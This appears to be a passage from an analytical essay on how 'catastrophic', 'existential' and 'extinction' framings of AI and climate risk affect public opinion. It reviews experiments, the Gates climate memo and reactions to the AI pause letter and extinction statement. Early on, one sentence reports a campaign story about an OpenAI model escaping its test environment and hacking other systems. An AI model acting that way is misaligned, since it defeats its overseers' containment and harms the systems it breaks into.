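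Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since their paper openly argues for mobilizing the public. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, produced it with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. The authors aren't skeptical about extinction, but they want campaigns to start from jobs and children because they hope this will lead to laws that also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits. They admit that the campaigns could instead get no further than age limits for chatbots. In that case, people who fear extinction would have helped pass laws that do almost nothing to prevent it.

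A more recent test suggests that campaigns don't have to choose between current problems and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups react to messages moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story that worked with both sides began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to establish how the wider public would react, but the finding is compatible with the earlier ranking, because extinction may be a poor opening and still be useful later in the argument.

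### Longer texts and a public lecture

Experiments that use short messages may underestimate how much wording can affect opinion. In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Americans read a single sentence for or against AI. The negative one mentioned many dangers, disrupted lives and the possible "end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

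An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used whole articles instead. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words about the benefits of AI, 877 read one about its risks, and a control group of 1,330 read only a short definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about benefits moved readers 0.24 points toward thinking that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, while the article about risks moved them 0.67 points the other way. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article about benefits didn't reduce it.

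The two articles covered the same topics, including jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the negative one was mainly about everyday harms. The experiment shows that a detailed account of such harms can change opinions, which fits Trippenbach and colleagues' advice, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the word "extinction". The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and this could only remove people from the groups that were given one. The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable, and they differed by 0.91 points.

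The largest reported change comes from a Harvard event in March 2026, where Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

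That figure exaggerates the change. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of the 40–60% range to the middle of the 60–80% range. Someone whose estimate went from 59% to 61% would have counted as moving 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

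The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the figures aren't forecasts of what will happen.

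The changes depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where a short passage hardly moved the AI experts.

Even the increase among newcomers has two possible explanations. The question included the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which specialists interpret differently. An hour of discussion may have convinced people that the outcome was more likely, or it may have widened their idea of what counts as disempowerment. Asking attendees about extinction and disempowerment separately, before and after the event, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

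### Changing the word but not the scenario

These studies all vary the events people read about as well as the words. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read about threats to humanity and another read about immediate problems such as bias, so the groups would have reacted differently even if no headline had contained the word "existential". The studies show that the choice of subject matters, but they can't show what happens when one person calls a danger "catastrophic" and another calls the same danger "existential".

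A pilot study by Rethink Priorities comes closest to answering that. In it, Americans rated how much they liked various causes and fields of work, two of which were described identically, as reducing risks from threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies "that place civilization at risk". The 710 people who saw names and descriptions together were randomly assigned to see this description under the name "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction".

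Rethink Priorities reports that people liked global catastrophic risk reduction fairly well, whether they saw the name, the description or both. But it doesn't discuss how the two labels compared when attached to the same description, and it warns that its samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences. At most about half of the 710 people can have seen each label. The study also measured how much people liked a field, not how likely or serious they thought the danger was. Someone might dislike the name "existential risk" because it sounds frightening, but still want governments to spend more on the problem.

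Another part of the pilot varied whether a description mentioned the end of humanity. For AI, one version described making advanced systems safe "through research and regulation", and the other described threats that could lead to human extinction. The harsher descriptions were generally less popular, except for pandemics, where people liked the cause about equally with or without a mention of "the destruction of humanity". The versions also differed in several other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a word either.

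A proper test would combine two comparisons, much as *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* varied two features of messages about AI separately: whether they stressed risk or progress, and whether they made AI seem human or machine-like. Half of the participants would read about a danger under a label alone, such as "a catastrophic risk from AI" or "an existential risk from AI". The other half would see the same labels attached to one fixed description, for example an AI-designed virus that kills everyone. Both labels would then be accurate, at least in ordinary usage. Everyone would rate how high a priority governments should give the danger. The results might look like this, on an invented scale from 1 to 7:

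| | "Catastrophic risk" | "Existential risk" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Label with the same description | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The bottom row gives the effect of the word when everyone knows what it refers to. In this example, "existential" sounds slightly more urgent, which adds 0.2 points. The top row also includes the effect of people imagining different events. If the word's tone matters equally in both rows, the difference between them measures the confusion:

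1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 points

Most of the gap would then disappear once speakers described the outcome. If the top row showed almost no difference, loose vocabulary would probably matter little to the public's priorities, even if it confused specialists. The researchers should also ask participants how many deaths they pictured and whether they thought humanity would recover, since errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.

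Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference requires about 880 people for each label:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.2)² ≈ 880

The four groups would therefore need about 3,500 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. Each extra label, such as "doom", would require another 880 people in the part with a description. "Extinction" would also fit the virus scenario, but it would contradict any scenario with survivors. A milder scenario, such as a cyberattack that kills 60 people, would test whether calling the attack "catastrophic", as California's law might, leads readers to give it the priority they would otherwise give only to much larger disasters.

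## What climate communication shows about alarming language

Climate change is an older case of the same problem. Politicians and officials have called it an "existential threat" for years, and experts still disagree about what the phrase means. Psychologists have also run experiments that compare different labels for the same danger. Research on AI lacks experiments of this kind.

### How climate change became "existential"

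Alarm about the climate is older than the phrase "existential threat". According to Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), a 1988 conference in Toronto declared that the consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Thirty years later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned world leaders that "we face a direct existential threat" (Common Dreams, 2018). He later called climate change a much bigger danger than the COVID-19 pandemic, "an existential threat for our planet and for our lives" (PassBlue, 2020).

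American Democrats had adopted the phrase by then. According to Osaka and Yoder (2020), in *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an ‘existential threat’?*, Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg all used it while seeking the party's presidential nomination. As president, Biden said that climate change was "literally an existential threat to our nation and to the world", a line that Pielke quotes in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*

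None of these remarks specifies what would cease to exist. Guterres could have meant that huge numbers of people would die, that some countries would disappear or that everyone would die. Some activists are more explicit. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin, 2024) quotes Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, who wrote in 2019 that human extinction from climate change depends largely on whether societies undergo revolutionary changes within a decade.

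Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* asked five experts the question in its title. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said the answer depends on the definition. He thinks it is "an abuse of the phrase" to apply it to futures in which people survive in a diminished state, although he worries about those futures too. The climatologist Michael Mann said climate change unquestionably threatens civilization, but he considered extinction very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios.

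Kennedy Mbeva, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, reserved the strict sense of "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, but also applied the word to small island states that rising seas may erase. The psychologist Renée Lertzman used it to describe a crisis of meaning. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò called climate change an existential threat to humanity, mainly because of how political systems respond to floods, fires and droughts.

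| What "existential" refers to | What is at stake | View in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human life | Mann thinks it very unlikely except in the worst scenarios |
| Collapse | Civilization | Mann finds it easy to envision; Baum worries about it but avoids the word "existential" |
| The end of a state or way of life | Territory, livelihoods and culture | Mbeva says some island states face this |
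| A crisis of meaning | People's sense of who they are and how to live | Lertzman thinks people are already struggling with it |

Mann answered yes and Baum answered "it depends", but both fear a collapse and neither predicts extinction, so they differ mostly in wording. Táíwò raises a more substantive issue. If institutions affect the death toll more than temperatures do, governments should put more of their effort into protecting people and sharing resources fairly.

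The third sense comes from a grievance much like Whittaker's objection to Hinton. McLaughlin points out that many indigenous groups have already lost their land, their culture and much of their population. A definition that counts only harm to the whole species can seem to treat those losses as minor. McLaughlin uses such a definition anyway, but says this choice doesn't mean extinction is the more troubling danger.

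The meaning given to "existential" also affects how much a government should be willing to spend. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that climate change is existential for some communities and island states, but sees no evidence that it threatens humanity's existence. It argues that a threat to all of humanity, such as an approaching asteroid, would justify almost any expense. Wrongly labeling climate change as that kind of threat, in its view, therefore encourages policies that cost more than they are worth. The warning about the label is fair, but even a real extinction risk wouldn't justify spending heavily on measures that barely reduce it.

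### Kemp's objection to the question

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the proposal that speakers name what is at risk, thinks the question "is climate change an existential threat?" isn't sensible. Besides the vagueness of "existential", he objects that no hazard is likely to kill everyone by itself.

Kemp illustrates this with a story set in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C. NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight, which worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, so the warming that the particles had masked arrives within decades. Meanwhile, an altered smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory, and the survivors can't rebuild the industry they need. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand. A more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same climate, so he would rather ask how much climate change adds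 to the total probability of extinction.

He accuses the philosophers Ord and William MacAskill of answering easier questions. Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, mainly considered whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale agriculture impossible. Someone could answer no to both questions and still expect climate change to help start a nuclear war.

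Kemp also finds a paradox in Ord's definition. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risks first and work out what its "potential" is afterwards, so humanity would be protecting something nobody can yet define. This objection is weaker, because people can agree that extinction would destroy humanity's potential without agreeing on the best possible future. It is more convincing for outcomes such as a permanent end to economic growth, which some would call a disaster and others a sensible way to live within the planet's limits.

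It still makes sense to ask whether climate change is an extinction threat if the term is defined. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an "extinction threat" as "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk". Someone can think climate change meets that definition without believing that warming alone would kill everyone. Most of the remaining vagueness is in "plausible" and "significant", which Kemp and colleagues admit are ambiguous.

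### Two attempts to grade the disaster

Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, begin with public warnings, such as David Attenborough's that inaction could lead to "the collapse of our civilizations". They observe that climate science has very little to say about whether this could happen, judging by the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research. They define collapse as a society's loss of the capacity to keep people safe, uphold the law and provide necessities such as food and water, and distinguish three degrees of it:

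- In a *local collapse*, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world largely adapts. Their example is the Syrian civil war, which followed a drought that climate change had made more than twice as likely, although political conflict and bad government may have mattered just as much.
- In a *broken world*, many cities and some whole countries have collapsed, and the surviving ones face persistent shortages of food and water.
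- In a *global collapse*, people have abandoned virtually all large cities, no working states remain and the world's population has fallen significantly.

Steel and colleagues regard these as possible stages of one process that might take a century or more, which makes it harder to say when a catastrophe has begun. The answer also depends on where people live. The Maldives might consider the risk of collapse from 1.5°C of warming intolerable, while Canada does not. Even the worst of the three stages isn't extinction, and it need not be permanent.

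*Climate Endgame* argues that "unclear terminology" undermines discussion of climate catastrophe, and offers a list of working definitions that use numbers. The table shows the main definitions and the number of deaths each would imply in a population of eight billion.

| Term | Loss of population | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Global decimation risk | At least 10% | 800 million |
| Global catastrophic risk | 25% | 2 billion |
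| Extinction risk | Everyone | 8 billion |

The first two also require severe disruption of vital worldwide systems such as the food supply. In all three, "risk" means a probability within a given period, while a "threat" is something that contributes to that risk. This separates two of the four meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh lists. Kemp and colleagues leave "existential risk" off their own list because they consider the usual definition "deeply ambiguous".

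These definitions would still cause trouble if someone compared AI with climate change. *Climate Endgame* uses "decimation" for what forecasting studies on AI often call a global catastrophe, and its own threshold for a catastrophe is two and a half times as high. A table that listed "global catastrophic risk" from both sources would make AI look worse than climate change even if the two were equally dangerous.

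Other scholars also use "collapse" differently. MacAskill uses it to mean losing the ability to make most industrial technology, which Kemp says has little to do with the usual concept. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that any such definition needs something that declines and a threshold below which it no longer works. Many public warnings don't specify what would decline or where the threshold is.

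### A quarrel over counting

*Climate Endgame* argued that scientists neglect catastrophic outcomes. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already overemphasize them. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios in the parts of recent IPCC reports on impacts, and found that about half were of the most extreme pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible. Kemp cites a different count, in which less than 10% of the IPCC's mentions of temperature rise were of 3°C or more, although over 60% of surveyed IPCC authors expected at least that much warming this century.

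Both counts can be right, since one covers the names of scenarios and the other covers temperatures. Neither counts catastrophes as *Climate Endgame* defines them, by how many people die. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues call it a common mistake to equate catastrophe with high temperatures. A fragile world could suffer a catastrophe with less warming.

They added a simple calculation that started another argument. Their chain of risk has five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome and the layers are independent, the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong is

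1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

Pielke called this a "simple math mistake". He argued that the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives

0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

Both answers are calculated correctly, but they differ by a factor of about 500 million because the first is the probability that *at least one* layer fails and the second is the probability that *all five* fail. Kemp and colleagues wrote that disaster could occur across any of the layers, and their sum follows from that assumption. The assumption is doubtful, however, because very high emissions might not cause a catastrophe if the climate were insensitive or societies adapted well. If a catastrophe required two failures, the probability would be about 0.1%. The result therefore depends on how many layers must fail, which the word "catastrophic" does not specify.

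The other replies were milder. Disaster researcher Ilan Kelman thought *Climate Endgame* should have drawn more on older research. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp and colleagues defend their terms but agree with him that a society's values influence what it regards as a risk. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga support research on the worst cases but fear that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and lead to inaction. They would prioritize projects in communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, where individuals can see that their efforts matter.

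Steel and colleagues anticipated the same worry and replied that the public already hears warnings of collapse, and that careful research could counter the sensational ones. Pielke dismissed their article as a repetition of Kemp's case. Both sides agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios, but they disagree, mainly about how much attention those scenarios already get.

### The Gates memo

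Bill Gates, a major funder of clean energy and global health, restarted the argument on October 28, 2025, with *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo to the upcoming UN climate summit in Brazil. He wrote that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise" and that the "doomsday view", in which it will "decimate civilization" within a few decades, is wrong.

Civilization could collapse without humanity dying out, so saying that humanity will survive doesn't refute the doomsday view Gates had just described. He gave another reason, that people will be able to live and thrive in most places for the foreseeable future, but many readers focused on the line about humanity's demise.

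Climate scientists objected that nobody serious had predicted human extinction from climate change. At an event reported in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), Katharine Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper claiming it would happen in this century or the next couple. Daniel Swain called the opening of Gates's memo a "false binary" because a great deal can go wrong between no problem at all and the end of the world. Wagner, in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, also accused Gates of attacking a straw man.

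The accusation is fair for the scientific literature, but less so for the public debate. Hallam had warned of extinction, and Kemp describes a popular book by Mark Lynas that concludes 5–6°C of warming could cause it. In the British listing study, people named climate change more often than any other likely cause of human extinction. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather also called Gates's target a straw man in The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo*, but he conceded that some people should be more careful about using "existential threat".

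Other reactions were less careful. President Trump announced that "I (WE!) just won the War on the Climate Change Hoax", and Gates called such responses a "gigantic misreading", according to Media Matters, a campaign group. Futurism responded that scientists have been clear that the climate crisis is "nothing less than an existential threat for humanity". Hayhoe's answer shows that this claim is untrue if "existential" means extinction. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025), a geographer who had long criticized the language of emergency, agreed with Gates that the risk is real but "not existential".

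If we drop the words "demise", "doomsday" and "existential", Gates and Hausfather agree that climate change is serious, that every bit of avoided warming helps, and that the poorest countries need more help with health and adaptation. They still disagree about money. Gates thinks weak climate projects divert funds from better uses, at a time when the vaccine fund Gavi faces a 25% cut. Hausfather replies that most of the roughly $2 trillion spent on clean energy worldwide in 2024 was middle- and high-income countries spending at home. If the United States canceled its subsidies for wind farms, it probably wouldn't spend the savings on vaccines abroad.

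Hayhoe goes further and rejects the idea of separate budgets. She compares poverty, hunger and disease to buckets people are trying to fill, and climate change to a hole in each. No definition of "existential" would settle this dispute, because it is about causes and spending. The phrase mattered because it gave Gates a claim he could easily deny, and Trump then celebrated the denial.

### Tests of "crisis" and "emergency"

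Some news organizations and campaigners have replaced "climate change" with "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" to convey more urgency. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* They randomly assigned 5,137 American adults to answer questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". The stronger terms were less familiar and did not make people more concerned than "climate change" did. The term used made little or no difference to people's support for climate policies or their willingness to eat less red meat.

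With about 1,000 people for each term, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two terms of roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 1,027) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

That is a small effect by the usual conventions, so "crisis" and "emergency" are unlikely to have a large benefit that the researchers missed.

Goldwert and colleagues (2024) got a similar result outside the United States. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* compared ten terms among 6,132 people in 63 countries and found no effect on their willingness to act. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, varied the terms in climate news. "Climate emergency" did not engage readers more than "climate change", and it made the news seem somewhat less credible.

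In these experiments, as in the second row of the hypothetical table in the previous section, people see different labels for the same danger. The results suggest that a more alarming word has little effect by itself when people already know what it refers to. They are weaker evidence about words that change what people picture. "Climate crisis" and "climate change" name the same process, but "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" can refer to outcomes that differ by billions of deaths.

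As with the catastrophe headlines about AI, testing a single exposure to "emergency" can't show the effect of years of repetition, which might make the word seem normal or lead people to stop noticing it.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Critics of alarming language, including the climate scientist Michael Mann, often fear that it makes people give up or stop listening. Mann calls climate change an existential threat to civilization, but told an audience at Harvard that "doomism" is scientifically unjustified and could lead to inaction, according to Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024). He evidently thinks people can hear that climate change threatens civilization without concluding that it is too late to act.

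*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), a well-known paper, seemed to confirm that alarming language can make people more skeptical. In its first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. After the dire ending, students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical about global warming. In the second experiment, 45 people watched frightening videos after some of them had been nudged toward thinking of the world as fair. Those who had been nudged were more skeptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer concluded that disaster for innocent people conflicts with a belief in a fair world, and that some people protect the belief by doubting the disaster.

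The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With about 22 people in each group, the second experiment needed an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would be very large for a brief message. When small studies do find an effect, they tend to overestimate it. The two articles in the first experiment also differed in more than how frightening they were, since only one offered solutions.

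*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of some news reports. It increased sharing of climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The largest increase from any intervention was 2.3% for belief in climate change and 2.6% for policy support.

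The researchers also measured effort by letting participants do a tedious number-checking task and having trees planted in return for completed pages. None of the interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, including the gloomy one. Fatigue may explain part of the reduction, because people had already worked through an intervention before the task. Even so, a message can spread widely without making people work harder for the cause, so counting shares is a poor way to judge a warning.

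Research on other subjects is more favorable to frightening messages. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with over 27,000 people, mostly from studies about health. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the paper found no circumstances in which they backfired. *Threatening communication* (Peters et al., 2013) looked only at the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to do something about it. In those experiments, the threat changed behavior only when people felt able to act. One person can do much less to stop climate change or an AI takeover than a smoker can do to quit smoking.

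*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert et al., 2025) compared 17 interventions on about 31,000 American adults. The most consistently effective one told people that acting together works and feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. The study didn't isolate the effect of fear, so it supports adding a reason to act but doesn't show that communicators should avoid mentioning the danger.

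Both sides in the argument over *Climate Endgame* cite the same study, Smith and Leiserowitz's *The role of emotion in global warming policy support and opposition* (2014). Bhowmik and colleagues cite it to warn that fear may lead to inaction. Beard and Kemp reply that the study found hope more effective than fear but worry more effective than hope, and that fear may fade into worry over time. But Smith and Leiserowitz surveyed people about emotions they already felt. People who support climate policy may worry *because* they take the problem seriously, so the survey can't show how a worrying message would affect someone else.

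History suggests that alarm can also lead to the wrong action. Burgess and colleagues point to exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilization in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues instead cite nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause famine, and credit the theory with encouraging disarmament. Pielke responds by citing the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration used the theory to defend the arms buildup it already favored, claiming that the buildup was preventing such a disaster.

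### Young people who think "humanity is doomed"

Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Over 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

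The 56% is easy to misread, because the survey did not define "doomed". Another answer gives a clue about what respondents meant. 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Even if all of these people also thought humanity was doomed, the share who agreed that it was doomed without being hesitant must be at least

56% − 39% = 17%

Some of them may not have wanted children anyway, or may have expected the end to come much later. But many were probably expressing despair or anger at governments, as some respondents to AI polls may be when they say AI will "destroy humanity".

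Burgess and colleagues cite figures from an early version of this survey when they suggest that climate catastrophism may be contributing to a mental health crisis among young people. The survey can't show that, because the researchers questioned everyone only once and didn't compare people who had heard apocalyptic language with people who hadn't. Floods, heat and government inaction could cause the same distress. Kemp and colleagues respond that careful discussion would do less harm than speculation, which is plausible, but the survey doesn't test that either.

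### What carries over to AI

The Gates episode applies most directly to AI risk. When a debate is about whether a danger is "existential", someone who denies that it will kill everyone can sound as if they deny the danger altogether. An AI researcher who says that extinction is unlikely, but that an AI-assisted attack could kill a million people, faces the same problem. The researcher could partly avoid it by mentioning the possible attack first.

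The results of the label experiments apply less well to AI. Most people have heard about climate change for decades and have settled views, so a new name does little to change them. Views about AI are newer, and a label could influence them more. This is one reason to run the experiment proposed in the previous section instead of relying on the climate results.

Scientists have also measured the effects of climate change. They can compare forecasts with temperature records and estimate how much warming contributed to a particular drought. When politicians exaggerate, readers can at least check their claims about the present. AI has caused measurable harm too, but scientists can't estimate the chance of a takeover from records of fraud or faulty software the way they estimate future warming from past warming.

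This advantage shrinks for the most severe outcomes, and good data on warming haven't produced agreement about collapse. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues, 2021) states that there is no way to verify claims that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. Kemp likewise complains that the whole study of extinction lacks proven methods for telling when a crisis would grow into a global calamity.

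The IPCC also attaches numbers to words about probability, so that "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A similar body for AI could do this for outcomes as well, and require authors to state whether "catastrophic" means 50 deaths or 800 million. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence on AI risks, but it was first published in January 2025, whereas the IPCC dates from 1988.

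An assessment body wouldn't necessarily clarify the worst outcomes. The IPCC had published 14 special reports by 2022, none of them on catastrophic climate change. Beard and Kemp blame this neglect partly on the IPCC's need for consensus, which pushes authors toward statements that everyone can accept, and they warn anyone designing a similar body for other global risks about the same problem. Researchers disagree about extinction from AI even more than about extinction from climate change, so a panel that needed consensus might leave it out.

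Americans were already divided by party over climate change when most of these studies took place. Hausfather observed that many readers of the Gates memo interpreted it according to their politics, and Vlasceanu and colleagues found that their interventions worked mainly on people who weren't already skeptical. Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen mainly among American liberals, so messages about AI may soon meet the same resistance.

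## How public statements on AI extinction risk were received

Much of the argument about Bill Gates's climate memo concerned one line about "humanity's demise". People who publish warnings about AI face the same problem, because readers respond to the outcome they think a text predicts. This section compares four texts, published between March 2023 and October 2025, that name different outcomes and ask for different things.

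| Text | Date | Outcome it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Extinction | That reducing the risk be "a global priority" |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Everyone dies | That nobody build superintelligence |
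| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025 | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met |

Critics may be hostile to a public statement on AI extinction risk because they misunderstand its wording, distrust the people behind it, or understand the forecast and think it is wrong. Clearer wording would remove only the misunderstandings.

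### The pause letter

More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The main text never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". It poses four increasingly alarming questions, and someone who worried only about the first could sign. The questions are whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of our civilization.

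Many signatories did have such limited worries. For their MIT course paper *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories, and 37 replied. A large majority did not, in the words of one, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". They were more concerned about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Hardly any of the respondents expected a pause. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice how fast AI was moving.

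There were exceptions, such as James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, so the 37 replies don't establish how common each view was among signatories. Still, they show that signing this letter is poor evidence that someone expects extinction.

WIRED's report had the headline *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. This exaggerated the letter's demand, since people could have kept using ChatGPT during the pause. The article itself described the demand correctly, but it mentioned the "distant prospect" of AI systems that could replace humans. This made the outcome sound more remote than it did in the letter, which gave no date and said only "eventually".

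Some of the sharpest criticism came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", was cited in the letter. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that the harms of "so-called AI are real and present" and result from what people and companies do. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They objected in particular to the letter's "powerful digital minds", which they called imagined.

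They had read the letter correctly, since it does use that phrase, but they disagreed with it about what AI systems are and which harms deserve attention. Struckman and Kupiec cite a similar complaint from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who called the text "a misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers" in the title of their own reply.

Other critics made complaints about the organizers that no change to the letter's wording would have answered. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* pointed out that the Musk Foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, and that some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the campaign to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future and that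 some critics trace back to eugenics.

The American public was more receptive. In an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, even though the pollsters told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the idea.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

Two months after the pause letter, which had not named extinction as a risk, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The first 350 or so signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

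"Extinction" is clearer than "existential", but the rest of the sentence still leaves a lot open.

| Phrase | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk of extinction" | A small chance that nobody should ignore | A likely outcome unless the world acts |
| "From AI" | AI systems act on their own | People use AI as a weapon |
| "Global priority" | One of many problems that need attention | One of the few most urgent problems |
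| "Alongside" | On the same list as pandemics and nuclear war | As dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war |

The example of pandemics also makes the statement harder to interpret, because COVID-19 left more than 99% of humanity alive. A reader could conclude that the signatories feared a disaster of roughly that size, or that they thought pandemics could cause extinction too. A columnist for Fortune (2023) objected that a risk doesn't have to be existential to be "societal scale", and gave the effects of social media as an example.

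The drafters kept the statement short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that they wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He said that a menu of 30 possible measures "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

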